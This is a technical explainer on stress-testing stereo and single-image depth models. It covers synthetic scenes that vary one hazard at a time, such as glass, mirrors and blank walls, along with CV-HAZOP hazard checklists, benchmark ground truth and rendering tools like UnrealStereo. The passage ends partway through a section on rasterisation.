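# Stress-testing vision and depth models by varying one hazard at a time in synthetic scenes

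## Why average accuracy hides dangerous failures

A perception model, usually a neural network trained on examples, turns camera images into a description of the surroundings, such as which objects are present or how far away they are. Developers usually judge such a model by its average error over a fixed set of test images with known answers. That average is useful for comparing models but much less useful for finding the conditions under which a model fails.

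Stress-testing with synthetic scenes is one way to look for conditions in which a model fails. A tester builds a scene in computer graphics software, renders it repeatedly while changing one troublesome property, such as the shininess of a table top, and records how the model's error changes. The method suits depth estimation well because a renderer can output the exact distance of every visible surface along with the picture.

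### Depth from two images and from one

A stereo model receives two photographs that two cameras, mounted side by side, took at the same moment. Software first aligns the pair so that any point in the scene lies on the same row of both images. The point still sits at a slightly different horizontal position in each, and the size of that shift, in pixels, is its disparity d. Near objects have large disparities and far objects small ones. If f is the focal length in pixels and B the distance between the cameras, the depth z is

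z = fB/d

*Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, by Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, reports that the cameras behind KITTI, a widely used set of driving images, are about 54 cm apart. With an assumed focal length of 700 pixels, the focal length times the camera spacing, fB, is 378. A point with a disparity of 40 pixels is then 9.45 m away, and a model that estimates 37 pixels places it at 10.2 m, less than a metre off. The same three-pixel mistake on a point with a disparity of 10 pixels moves it from 37.8 m to 54 m. For small mistakes, the depth error per pixel of disparity grows with the square of the distance.

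The hard part of stereo vision is matching each pixel in the left image to its partner in the right. *UnrealStereo* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2016) describes most stereo algorithms as minimising a sum of two terms. One term grows when the matched patches look different, and the other grows when neighbouring pixels receive very different disparities. The first works only if a surface looks alike from both cameras and has enough pattern to tell its patches apart, and the second only if depth mostly varies smoothly. A network that maps image pairs straight to disparities need not minimise any such sum when it runs, but its input contains the same ambiguities.

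A single-image (or monocular) depth model has no disparity to work with, so it relies on cues such as perspective and the usual size of things. Since a photograph of a doll's house can look just like one of a house, many of these models output depth only up to an unknown scale and offset. *NTIRE 2025 Challenge on HR Depth from Images* (Zama Ramirez, Tosi and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition about glass and mirrors whose organisers correct for this before computing the error. They multiply each predicted depth map by one number and add another, choosing both by least squares to bring the map as close as possible to the true depth.

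### Measuring the error

Every score needs ground truth, the correct answer for each pixel, which comes either from the renderer or from a sensor. The metrics that matter most here are these:

- The bad-pixel rate is the share of pixels whose disparity error exceeds a threshold, here 3 pixels.
- The end-point error (EPE) is the mean absolute disparity error, in pixels.
- The absolute relative error (AbsRel) is the mean of the depth error divided by the true depth. It is common for single-image models.

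The bad-pixel rate and the average end-point error (EPE) can disagree. If 99 of 100 pixels are perfect and one is off by 50 pixels, the bad-pixel rate is 1% and the EPE is 0.5 pixels. If all 100 are off by half a pixel, the EPE is still 0.5 pixels but the bad-pixel rate is zero. These situations are very different for a vehicle, so it helps to report both metrics.

Thresholds vary as well. Geiger and colleagues chose 3 pixels to allow for almost all of the calibration and laser error in their ground truth. KITTI's newer *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015* counts a pixel as correct if its error is below 3 pixels or below 5%, which allows larger errors on near objects. At a disparity of 100 pixels, for example, an error of 4 pixels still passes.

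### A street light, a car window and a white wall

A hazard factor is a property of the scene, lighting, weather or camera that can degrade a perception model's output. The hazardous region is the pixels where the factor is present. The severity level is the factor's setting, from absent or mild to extreme.

For a street light, the hazard factor is thinness, the hazardous region is the few columns of pixels the pole covers, and severity rises as the pole narrows. A method that favours smooth depth tends to blend the pole into the background. Zhang and colleagues use this example because the light covers so little of the image, but missing it could be disastrous for a self-driving car. Strong recent models still have this problem. *Left-Right-Consistent Iterative Stereo Matching via Cross-Injection* (2026) reports that FoundationStereo, a large network meant to work on unfamiliar scenes, sometimes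 "smears" street lamps against the sky, and that the paper's modification of the network makes the smearing worse.

A car window is transparent and often reflective. Light from the glass and light from the seats behind it reach the camera together, so one patch of the image has two plausible disparities. A test could vary the severity from a nearly opaque pane to clear glass. The correct depth is open to dispute, so a tester has to choose one before scoring any model. Zama Ramirez and colleagues grant that a model which returns the distance of the objects behind a pane has not obviously failed, but they count it as a failure because a robot may have to grasp a glass or avoid a glass door.

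Evidence on how current models handle reflective and transparent surfaces varies in quality. *PromptStereo* (2026) finds that FoundationStereo still performs poorly on them, but the paper promotes a competing method and relies on example pictures for this claim. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) tests twelve single-image depth networks on 123 photographs with hand-annotated mirrors and finds that they are fooled on 69.1% of frames on average.

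A white wall is the simplest example. The hazard factor is lack of texture, the hazardous region is the wall, and severity rises as the pattern on the wall gets fainter. The size of the blank area also matters, because a model can fill in a small blank patch from its edges but has little information in the middle of a large one.

### How an average dilutes a local failure

Let a be the hazardous region's share of the scored pixels, E_h the bad-pixel rate inside it and E_r the rate everywhere else. The rate for the whole image is

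E = a·E_h + (1 − a)·E_r

Suppose a hazardous region covers 2% of the image and a model gets 60% of it wrong. The region then adds only 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 percentage points to the model's overall error. If the model also errs on 1% of the remaining pixels, its overall error is 2.18%, which looks low. A second model that errs on 5% of the hazardous region and 2.5% of the rest has an overall error of 2.55%. It ranks lower, although it would be a much better choice if the hazardous region were an obstacle.

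A street light can cover much less than 2% of an image. The 2012 KITTI images measure 1240 by 376 pixels, about 466,000 in total. A pole 6 pixels wide and 200 tall covers 1,200 of them, or 0.26%, so a model that misses the whole pole loses only about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy on that image. The 2015 benchmark pools the ground-truth pixels of 200 test images. If only one of them contained such a pole, missing it would change the score by roughly 0.001 points, which is usually too little to show on a leaderboard that prints two decimals.

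KITTI 2012 scores reflective surfaces separately, and the effect shows up in its results. *MonSter++* (Cheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares seven stereo networks on this benchmark. The figures below are the percentages of pixels whose disparity is off by more than 3 pixels, including points that only one of the cameras can capture.

| Network | All pixels | Reflective regions |
|---|---|---|
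| MonSter++ | 1.07% | 3.45% |
| NMRF-Stereo | 1.35% | 8.11% |
| Selective-IGEV | 1.38% | 4.38% |
| LoS | 1.38% | 4.45% |
| IGEV | 1.44% | 5.00% |
| CREStereo | 1.46% | 7.27% |
| ACVNet | 1.47% | 8.67% |

MonSter++ ranks first both overall and on reflective regions, but for the other networks the overall score is a very poor guide to performance on shiny surfaces. Their scores on all pixels are within 0.12 points of one another, yet on reflective regions the worst of them has about twice the error of the best. NMRF-Stereo is second best overall but second worst on reflective regions.

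The stereo results of the NTIRE competition, which used images chosen for their glass and mirrors, show the same pattern. The entry with the fewest errors over all pixels (19.27%, at a stricter threshold of 2 pixels) came fourth of five on transparent and mirror surfaces, where it got 52.30% of pixels wrong. The single-image half of the competition was an exception. Its ranking was identical on both sets of pixels, and the winner was more accurate on transparent and mirror surfaces, where 87.67% of its depths fell within about 5% of the truth, against 82.13% elsewhere. However, Zama Ramirez and colleagues observe that the entries cope with an oven door but still struggle with mirrors and water. A score for "transparent or mirror" pixels is itself an average over different materials and severity levels, so it can also hide failures.

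### What KITTI and Middlebury contain

KITTI is one of two collections of real images that supply much of the evidence about stereo models. Geiger and colleagues recorded it by driving a station wagon with cameras and a rotating laser scanner through a mid-size city, the countryside and along highways. To get ground truth for an image, they merged its laser scan with those from the five frames before and the five after, then projected the combined points into the image. This gave values for about half the pixels. They then deleted ambiguous areas such as windows and fences by hand. They also left out badly lit scenes such as tunnels when choosing the 194 training and 195 test pairs for the 2012 set. If a model gets a car window entirely wrong where the window has no ground truth, the average excludes those errors instead of just diluting them.

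The Middlebury images show static indoor scenes. In *High-Resolution Stereo Datasets with Subpixel-Accurate Ground Truth*, Scharstein, Hirschmüller and colleagues (2014) projected a series of striped patterns that gave each projector pixel its own code, then matched the codes between the two camera images to get the disparity. The disparities for their 33 scenes are accurate to about 0.2 pixels on most surfaces. Reflective surfaces were a problem here too. In a motorcycle scene, the team photographed the glossy parts first, then painted them with a clay solution so the patterns would show up. In somewhat under half of the scenes, they removed faulty surfaces by hand, mostly reflective ones.

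Neither collection has general labels for which hazard an image or pixel contains and how severe it is. KITTI's reflective regions are a partial exception because their labels give the type of hazard but not its severity. The hazards also can't be adjusted one at a time in a finished photograph, for example by making a windscreen slightly duller while keeping everything else the same. The Middlebury team varied only the lighting and exposure while taking its pictures, typically with four lighting set-ups and eight exposures.

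In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues doubt that collecting more images solves the problem by itself. More sequences don't necessarily add variety, and each one needs ground truth, which is tedious to produce and prone to error. They prefer to check existing datasets against CV-HAZOP, a checklist of visual hazards.

### Changing one thing and holding the rest

Suppose a tester wants to know whether shiny paint causes depth errors, and compares the shiny cars in KITTI with the dull ones. The shiny cars may also be closer, or more often in direct sun, and the difference in error mixes all of this together. In a rendered scene the tester can run a sweep: a series of renderings in which one hazard factor moves through its severity levels while the geometry, the lights and the cameras stay fixed. The unchanged version is the base scene. The model, or system under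 test, is already trained and stays fixed as well. If E(s) is the error in the hazardous region at severity s, and E(0) the error over the same pixels in the base scene, then the quantity of interest is

E(s) − E(0)

Making a car door shinier doesn't move it, so the ground truth stays the same and any change in error must come from the shine. Strictly, the result applies only to one scene from one viewpoint, so a general claim requires testing many scenes and viewpoints.

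The idea of varying one hazard at a time is older than deep learning. In *A Taxonomy for Stereo Computer Vision Experiments*, Maimone and Shafer recommended taking synthetic images with known disparities and adding disturbances "along independent dimensions of the imaging model". For example, they blurred a virtual checkerboard by 1, 2 and 4 pixels, turned the camera's optical axis by 1, 2 and 4 degrees, and dimmed the light to a half, a quarter and an eighth of its intensity. They also acknowledged that synthetic images give complete ground truth but miss much of the complexity of real ones.

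Later datasets put parts of this into practice. Neilson and Yang rendered 30 stereo pairs at three camera distances and three noise levels, for 270 combinations. The Tsukuba dataset shows the same synthetic office video under four illuminations. Haeusler and Kondermann drew artificial patterns that provoke typical stereo failures, with no three-dimensional scene behind them. Zendel and colleagues list what appears to be the same material as four small sets, each for one problem, such as textureless areas. These collections fixed their images and settings in advance, whereas UnrealStereo lets the tester change materials in a realistic scene and render it again.

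### Adversarial examples and image corruptions

Researchers also probe vision models with gradient-based adversarial examples. An algorithm takes an ordinary image, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the model's error, and shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the error. The resulting pattern is specific to the model and need not correspond to anything a camera would record. Zhang and colleagues object that such attacks require a differentiable model, while material changes work on any algorithm and are easy to look for in the real world. The first point matters less now that neural networks dominate depth estimation, but the second still holds, because an engineer can check with a camera whether a network fails on polished metal. However, the adversarial method actively searches for bad cases, while a sweep of one hazard measures only the settings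 that somebody thought to include.

Image corruptions are two-dimensional filters, such as noise, blur or a grey veil that imitates fog, which a tester applies to photographs at increasing strength. They are easy to apply and keep the real image and its ground truth. They may be sufficient for hazards that arise inside the camera, such as sensor noise, but they fall short when the effect depends on the shape of the scene. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, which a uniform veil does not reproduce. On a curved, polished surface, a highlight appears in a different place for each camera in a stereo pair, and its shift between the two images doesn't match the depth of the surface. Reproducing this correctly in both images requires a model of the surface, the lights and the cameras.

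## How hazards are listed before testing

Before running any sweeps, a tester needs a list of hazards, such as glass, mirrors and fog. Safety engineers have a procedure called hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which is more systematic than listing hazards from memory. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, trace it to the chemical process industry, where engineers used it to study flows through pipework. They combined an attribute of the flow, such as pressure or volume, with a guide word such as "more" or "less". They then worked out what each combination, such as "more pressure", would mean in that pipe and what harm could follow.

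### From pipework to cameras

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied HAZOP to computer vision. They preferred it to two other standard methods, one that starts from the ways each component can fail and another that works back from an accident to its causes. HAZOP suits systems that analysts know little about at the start, and its guide words help them think of hazards.

CV-HAZOP treats computer vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, and bounces off one or more objects before it reaches the camera. The camera turns the light into digital data, and an algorithm extracts a result from the data. Information can be lost or distorted at every step, and a hazard is anything that causes this. Analysts file each hazard under the place where the loss or distortion first occurs. For example, if fog makes a model misjudge the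 distance of a car, the hazard belongs to the medium, even though the error only appears in the algorithm's output.

The model has seven locations: light sources, the medium, a single object, several objects in relation to one another, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters. The medium's are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties (such as polarisation) and particles. The analysts then applied 17 guide words to every parameter. Seven come from ordinary HAZOP studies, and Zendel and colleagues added or adapted the other ten, such as "spatial periodic" and "faster", to cover deviations in space and time. The 52 parameters and 17 guide words give 884 combinations.

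### From combination to risk

For each combination, the analysts wrote down at least one meaning, the direct consequences and the resulting risks. These entries come from the published *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, in slightly simplified wording:

| Location / guide word / parameter | Meaning | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light Sources / More / Number | More light sources than expected | Too much light | Overexposure of the whole image |
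| Light Sources / More / Number | More light sources than expected | Too few shadows | Confusion in algorithms that use shadows |
| Object / More / Transparency | Highly transparent object | Transparent object | Object not recognised |
| Objects / Spatial periodic / Positions | Objects of the same kind at regular intervals | Geometrically regular pattern | Stereo mismatches and wrong distances |

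One combination can lead to several risks. Extra lamps can wash out the pattern on a surface, which leaves a stereo model with nothing to match. They can also remove shadows, which is more likely to matter for a single-image model that uses shadows as a cue. If the error rises after a tester adds lamps to a virtual room, the tester still has to find out which effect caused it.

The transparency entry describes the car window discussed earlier. A neighbouring entry describes how glass can also distort the objects behind it so that an algorithm fails to recognise them.

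As an example of the periodic entry, suppose identical fence posts stand half a metre apart, 10 m from a stereo camera with the focal length and lens spacing used above (fB = 378, f = 700 pixels). If the fence is parallel to the image, neighbouring posts are 700 × 0.5/10 = 35 pixels apart. The correct disparity is 37.8 pixels. An algorithm that matches a post to its neighbour gets either 2.8 or 72.8 pixels, which puts the fence at 135 m or 5.2 m. Both wrong matches look perfect locally, so sharper images don't help.

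Some combinations are less useful. The entries for a light source that moves faster than expected include relativistic effects, which are irrelevant to driving. Some combinations have only the note "MISSING", and many refer the reader to another entry. Going through every combination produces entries like these, so someone has to filter the list before using it.

### How the list was made and tested

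Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine computer vision experts worked on the *CV-HAZOP* analysis for a year. Several people examined each combination separately, then compared and discussed their results. At least three people covered each location. The analysis produced 947 entries.

To test the list, Zendel and colleagues asked six experts to pick out the entries relevant to stereo vision. The experts rejected 552, could not judge 106 from existing images, and kept 289. They then looked for these hazards in three collections of real images and drew a rough outline around at least one example of each hazard they found. They found 34 hazards in the 2006 Middlebury images, 57 in the 2014 ones and 76 in KITTI.

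The team then ran six stereo algorithms on the images and counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than 2 pixels. The table gives the error rate inside the outlined areas divided by the error rate over the whole image.

| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block matching on brightness (SAD) | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Block matching on local patterns (census) | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
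| Semi-global block matching | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| Cross-scale cost aggregation | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.05 |

All 18 ratios are above 1, and a typical value is about 1.6. Because the whole image includes the outlined areas, the ratios slightly understate the gap between hazardous and ordinary regions. If the outlines covered 10% of the pixels, for example, a ratio of 1.6 would mean that the error rate was about 1.7 times as high inside them as outside.

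To check whether the outlined areas gave different error rates simply because they were smaller than the whole image, the team placed boxes of the same size at random positions. The error rates in these boxes were close to those for the whole image, whereas boxes centred on the hazards gave rates close to those inside the outlines. The difference therefore came from the location of the areas rather than their size. The KITTI results are less reliable because its laser scanner performs poorly on many of the same hazards. Only 37.4% of the outlined pixels have ground truth, compared with 45.7% of all pixels.

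This is good evidence that the marked areas are hard, but weaker evidence for the checklist, because experts may be able to spot the difficult parts of an image without one. A stronger test would have compared their outlines with those of experts who worked without the checklist.

### What existing datasets leave out

A checklist can also show which hazards a dataset lacks. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel and colleagues surveyed 28 stereo datasets and examined several with a checklist made for stereo. Because different analysts interpreted the same generic entry in quite different ways, they rewrote the relevant entries to describe what an image must contain. For instance, "Medium / Less / Transparency" became fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance. They quickly cut the initial list of about 750 entries to 350, then merged or dropped more until 117 were left.

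The list was applied to public datasets that had ground truth and at least ten images. At least two people analysed each dataset.

| Dataset | Content | Hazards found, of 117 |
|---|---|---|
| HCI Training | Difficult real road scenes | 16 |
| Freiburg | Synthetic road and animation scenes | 16 |
| Sintel | Animated film | 16 |
| KITTI (2012 and 2015) | Real road scenes | 14 |
| Middlebury (all editions) | Real indoor scenes | 14 |

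No dataset covered a seventh of the list. Together, the datasets covered 48 hazards, or 41% of the list. Another 50 appeared in none of them, and the remaining 19 apparently appeared only in cases that the team excluded because the area was too small, ground truth was missing or the experts disagreed. The survey dates from 2017, so newer datasets may have filled some of the gaps.

The missing hazards fall into two groups. An algorithm should give a meaningful result on what the team calls border cases, such as a lamp and its reflection on the same image row, or two dirty cameras with different patterns of dirt. It may fail on negative cases, such as a cracked lens or one camera out of focus, but it should fail in a well-defined way, for example by marking the affected pixels as invalid. A tester who scores only the disparity error would treat a pixel marked invalid the same as one given a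 wrong disparity.

The size rule may miss small hazards. Analysts looked for hazards large enough to have a meaningful effect, for example 1/64 of the image (about 1.6%). The street light from the previous section covers 0.26% of a KITTI image, so it probably would not have counted. Zendel and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend labels within images so that small hazards aren't outweighed by their surroundings.

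They also ran nine stereo algorithms on the datasets. For every algorithm and dataset, images with a listed hazard were more common among the difficult images. However, one image per hazard is little evidence of how much of that hazard an algorithm can tolerate. The team therefore called for test data of gradually increasing difficulty, which a sweep provides, to find the point at which each algorithm fails.

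### Hazards that affect lasers too

A vehicle may back up its cameras with a LiDAR sensor, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023), Zendel, Huemer and colleagues examined which hazards affect both sensors. They added the laser emitter as a new location, along with parameters for how the sensor combines its measurements. Five experts produced 136 LiDAR entries, each linked to an entry on the stereo list. For example, a highly transparent object is invisible to a stereo camera, while a LiDAR sensor measures the distance to the scenery behind it.

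The team then checked A2D2, an Audi driving dataset with both camera and LiDAR data. An image classifier selected 3,455 of about 41,000 frames as possibly hazardous, and people inspected the matching LiDAR data. Of the 2,691 overexposed frames, 2,462 had no LiDAR degradation, often because the overexposed area was sky. Degradation was much more common in the 639 frames with particles, many of which showed spray from wet roads. It was mild in 245 of these frames and strong in 181.

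Laboratory tests gave similarly mixed results. With a round glass pitcher about 2.5 m from the sensor, 99% of measured points were outliers and the average offset was 1.7 m, because many pulses reached the wall behind the pitcher. Bright infrared lamps aimed at a test object had no noticeable effect, but lamps facing the sensor left gaps in the data. These figures come from one low-cost sensor and may not hold for others, but they show why laser measurements can be poor ground truth for glass, which is one reason to use rendered glass scenes instead.

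### Starting from the model's mistakes

CV-HAZOP starts with the scene and works towards the algorithm. Molloy and McDermid, at the University of York, instead apply guide words to a perception system's output. "No" means that the system misses a relevant object, "as well as" that it reports an object that isn't there, and "other than" that it puts an object in the wrong class. They also add "intermittent", for objects that come and go or change class between images.

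Their examples include a Tesla that mistook a cloud formation for a crossing truck and another that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. They use "late" for the fatal Uber accident in Tempe, Arizona, where the system identified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. The system had repeatedly reclassified her, erasing the record of her movement each time.

An analyst using this method works through one driving scenario at a time and fills in a table. Each row lists the function (such as adaptive cruise control), the parameter (such as the distance to the vehicle in front), the guide word and the resulting deviation. Further columns cover possible causes, consequences and requirements that would reduce the risk. If the guide word is "more", for instance, the system overestimates the distance and may follow too closely. If it is "less", the system underestimates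 the distance and could brake for no reason, which might lead to a rear-end collision.

This helps testers choose what to measure. The end-point error (EPE) is the same for an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size, but the two can have very different consequences on a road. Testers using the York method still need a list of visual hazards, because "distance too large" doesn't describe a scene they can render. They could use the York method to decide which errors matter, then use CV-HAZOP to look for scene conditions that might cause them.

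### Turning an entry into a sweep

AIT (2014), the Austrian institute behind the CV-HAZOP checklist, presented the analysis alongside VITRO, a set of tools that generates test images with depth and segmentation ground truth. To turn a checklist entry into a sweep, a tester needs a property of the scene to vary, a range of severity levels, and a way to mark the hazardous region. The checklist gives no numbers for severity. The phrase "more than expected" also needs a baseline, which the base scene can provide.

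Entries with "more" or "less" are usually the easiest to turn into a scene parameter. "Light Sources / More / Intensity" becomes the power of a lamp, "Medium / Less / Transparency" the density of fog, and "Object / More / Transparency" the opacity of a material. Regular patterns need more thought. For the fence, a tester could start with evenly spaced posts and shift each one by a growing random amount, so that severity falls as the pattern breaks up. But moving the posts changes the ground truth and which pixels they cover, so the difference E(s) − E(0) over the same pixels no longer isolates the hazard. Painting a repeating pattern on a flat wall avoids this problem.

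Marking hazardous regions is easier in a rendered scene than in a photograph. Zhang and colleagues say that UnrealStereo makes the earlier hazard framework practical because it automatically produces masks of those regions.

Many entries resist this treatment:

- Some are too vague. "Objects / Other than / Positions" has the consequence "unexpected scene" and the risk that the algorithm completely misinterprets it.
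- Some have no natural scale. Swapped colour channels in one camera are either present or absent.
- Some need physics that ordinary rendering software leaves out, such as polarisation.
- Some need a sequence of images, such as a light that flickers out of step with the camera.
- Some depend on another parameter. For regularly arranged light sources, the checklist says only that the consequences depend on the combination.

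A tester can still render many of these as individual scenes, but will get only a pass or fail for each one, not a curve of error against severity.

### Why the list is never complete

Molloy and McDermid describe finding hazards as a creative process. Guide words make analysts less likely to overlook something obvious, but they provide no rule for when to stop. CV-HAZOP had 947 entries when it first appeared, and Zendel (2023), in *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, puts the number at over 1,000.

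Any coverage figure is hard to interpret because the list of hazards may be incomplete. A dataset that contains 70% of the listed hazards may contain a much smaller share of all the hazards that matter. The percentage also gives every listed hazard equal weight, so a rare rainbow effect counts as much as fog.

Comparing the lists of analysts who work independently would give a rough idea of how many hazards are missing. Suppose one team finds 80 relevant hazards, another finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. If the teams were independent and all hazards were equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 80 × 60/48 = 100. The teams found 92 between them, so about eight would be missing. In practice, both teams would have the same training and use the same guide words, and neither would easily think of the strangest cases, so the number missing would probably be higher.

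Learned models make the problem worse. The six algorithms in the original test all followed hand-written matching rules, so it is fairly clear why a blank wall or a regular fence should cause errors. A neural network's errors also depend on its training images. It may fill in a blank wall correctly because those images included thousands of walls, then fail on an ordinary object from an unusual angle. Molloy and McDermid note that learned models often fail outside their training data and can be overconfident on inputs that were rare in it.

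The checklist partly covers the effects of training. According to one entry, a light source in a new position will reduce an algorithm's detection rate if its developers trained it on old scene data. But a tester can't learn from the list which positions were rare in a particular training set, and the developers may not know either. Nobody would have found the confusion between the moon and a traffic light by reasoning about lost information, because the camera recorded the moon clearly.

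Testers can fill some gaps in the list by looking at the images with the largest errors, guessing what they have in common, and adding it. Zendel and colleagues consider this useful but warn that it favours whatever the chosen error metric picks up and repeats the dataset's redundancies. It also can't reveal a hazard that isn't in the images. The original team planned to update the checklist with lessons from tests and from systems in use, but this would add such hazards only after they had caused a failure.

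## Rendering a scene with one hazard changed

After choosing a hazard from the list, the tester renders it. Zhang and colleagues built UnrealStereo for this purpose. It uses a video game engine to produce the images, the true depths and the hazard masks.

### From a game scene to a stereo pair

UnrealStereo runs on Unreal Engine 4, software for making video games. A plugin called UnrealCV lets an outside program control the engine while it runs. Qiu, Zhong and colleagues explain in *UnrealCV* (2017) that properties such as a camera's position or a lamp's brightness each have an address, and the program sends short commands to read or change them. To run a sweep, the program sets the hazard to its first level, saves the two images with their depths and masks, and repeats this for each remaining level.

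The second camera follows the first at a fixed distance, so the tester only positions the first. With two cameras, the tool renders 30 to 60 frames per second, so a sweep of ten levels from ten viewpoints can take a few seconds.

Zhang and colleagues prepared one scene for each of four hazards:

| Hazard factor | Objects in the scene | What the tester changes |
|---|---|---|
| Specularity (mirror-like shine) | A television screen | Roughness of its metallic material |
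| Lack of texture | The wall and ceiling of a room | Scale of their surface pattern |
| Transparency | A sliding glass door | Opacity of the glass |
| Depth jumps | Bamboo, fences and plants | The thin objects in view |

Roughness describes how widely a surface scatters the light it reflects. A rough screen looks dull and much the same from both cameras. As the roughness falls, the screen begins to mirror the room.

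To make the wall look blank, the team stretched its pattern instead of deleting it, to keep the room realistic. If a pattern is stretched far enough, its brightness barely varies within a small patch. The glass door is the simplest case, because lowering its opacity lets more of the background show through.

The fourth scene has no setting for severity. It contains thin objects of various sizes and poses, which the team didn't grade by difficulty. The scene therefore shows how models perform on thin objects in general, but not how their performance changes as the hazard gets more severe.

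The engine outputs depth, which the tool converts to disparity. To check the result, Zhang and colleagues shifted the pixels of one image by their disparities and compared it with the other image. This check makes most sense in the base scene, because on a mirror-like screen the images would not match even if every disparity were correct. Reflections shift differently from the screen itself between the two views.

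### Why glass was missing from the depth map

As a game engine draws a frame, it keeps a depth buffer, which holds the distance to the nearest solid surface at each pixel. Zhang and colleagues report that transparent objects were missing from Unreal's buffer and that they corrected this, but they don't explain the cause. Most game engines leave these objects out because of the order in which they draw. They draw solid objects first and record their distances, then blend transparent objects such as glass over the finished picture. The engine checks the buffer to see whether a wall hides the glass, but it doesn't record the glass's distance, because doing so might make it discard other transparent objects further back.

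This is harmless in a game but would invalidate a test. Suppose the glass door is 4 m away and the wall behind it is 8 m away. With the camera from the earlier examples (fB = 378), the door has a disparity of 94.5 pixels and the wall 47.25. An uncorrected buffer gives the wall's disparity as the ground truth, even when the glass is almost opaque. A model that outputs the correct disparity for a nearly opaque door is therefore marked wrong by about 47 pixels, while one that outputs the wall's disparity through clear glass gets a perfect score, so the measured error would seem to fall as the hazard grew.

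One remedy is to render depth a second time with all glass treated as solid. The ground truth is then the first surface along each line of sight, which is also the convention the NTIRE organisers chose for panes of glass.

Other software has a similar problem. *Infinite Photorealistic Worlds using Procedural Generation* (2023), which introduced the scene generator Infinigen, reports that the depth output of the graphics program Blender is noisy for water, fog, smoke and semi-transparent objects. Infinigen therefore computes depth directly from the shapes in the scene. Number formats can also cause errors, so UnrealStereo stores depth as floating-point numbers. An 8-bit integer has only 256 values, which would be about 40 cm apart if spread evenly over 100 m.

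### Masks without hand labelling

The tool also produces an object mask, which gives each object its own colour. A person records each object's material once, for example that a statue is metal or a door is glass. For any later image, the program looks up each pixel's object in the mask and marks the pixel if that object's material is hazardous.

Labelling the objects in a scene once, instead of in every image, saves a great deal of work. Zhang and colleagues recorded 10,825 image pairs in six scenes, which contained hundreds of objects on average and more than 1,000 in the largest. Labelling those objects took some effort, but they could then have recorded another thousand images without labelling anything more.

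Hazardous regions in real photographs have to be marked by hand. To check their findings, the team had annotators trace shiny and blank regions in Middlebury and KITTI images with Photoshop's selection tool. They traced transparent regions only in KITTI, since Middlebury has few transparent objects. Each new photograph needs new tracing, even if it shows the same street. The annotator also has to decide when a faintly patterned wall counts as blank.

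An automatic mask based on material labels also stays the same at every severity level in a sweep, as the comparison E(s) − E(0) requires. A program could instead find blank regions in any image by looking for areas where brightness hardly changes, but more of a wall would meet that test as its pattern fades, so each level would be scored on different pixels.

However, these masks record where a material is, not where it causes problems for a model. A polished statue gets the same label in a dark corner as under a bright lamp. If a window and its wooden frame form a single object, the glass mask may also include the frame. The reflections a shiny object casts onto the floor fall outside its mask.

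### Where the scenes come from

Zhang and colleagues bought their six scenes from Unreal's marketplace: a small room, a temple, three houses and a block of street. Such scenes cost less than $50 or are free, and professional artists have furnished them plausibly. According to Qiu and colleagues, the licence lets researchers release a compiled version that others can run, but not the original files, so anyone who wants to add a glass door in the editor has to buy the scene. Six scenes are also a small sample, and probably not a representative one.

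Infinigen generates landscapes and rooms procedurally, using randomised code in Blender, so each run gives a new scene. Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it to test single-image depth models in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*. They made 13,693 variations of 38 scenes. Because code also defines the shape of each object, they could lengthen the legs of a chair, which would be cumbersome with an ordinary 3D model. They also chose Infinigen because none of the nine models they tested had trained on its scenes.

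Random generation produces many poor scenes. For *Zero-Shot Depth from Defocus* (2026), the team started with 500 Infinigen rooms and kept only 200 after manually rejecting those with faulty layouts or badly placed cameras. Manual review is a sensible way to remove errors such as a chair stuck in a wall, but an overly strict reviewer might also remove the awkward views that a stress test needs. Infinigen also can't produce scenes that its rules don't cover.

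A third option is to collect single objects. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) selected 2,618 3D models from Sketchfab for *MAPS*, a dataset for testing image classifiers. A Blender program renders each model with any combination of nine settings for the camera, light and background colour. An earlier collection, PUG:ImageNet, used Unreal Engine to render 724 objects and also varied their texture and size. Its creators released only finished images, so users cannot add intermediate levels.

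Galella and colleagues used a search algorithm to look for settings at which a standard classifier recognised each of their objects. Three classifiers failed on the same five objects, mostly long ones such as a train. The objects were fine, but they covered very few pixels even at the closest camera setting. When the team moved the camera closer still, one of the classifiers recognised all five. Without this check, a tester might have blamed the classifiers for failures caused by the camera's distance.

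Single objects against a plain background are less useful for depth estimation. A shiny object has no surroundings to reflect, a transparent one has nothing behind it to show through, and a single-image model has little perspective to use. The selection of objects also depends on what people upload. *MAPS* covers at least 80% of ImageNet's categories for vehicles, furniture and musical instruments, but only about 13% of those for mammals.

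### Rasterisation and ray tracing

Unreal Engine 4 mainly uses rasterisation, which projects each surface onto the image and colours the pixels it covers. Handling surfaces one at a time makes rendering fast, but it makes reflections difficult because the colour of a shiny screen depends on the objects around it.

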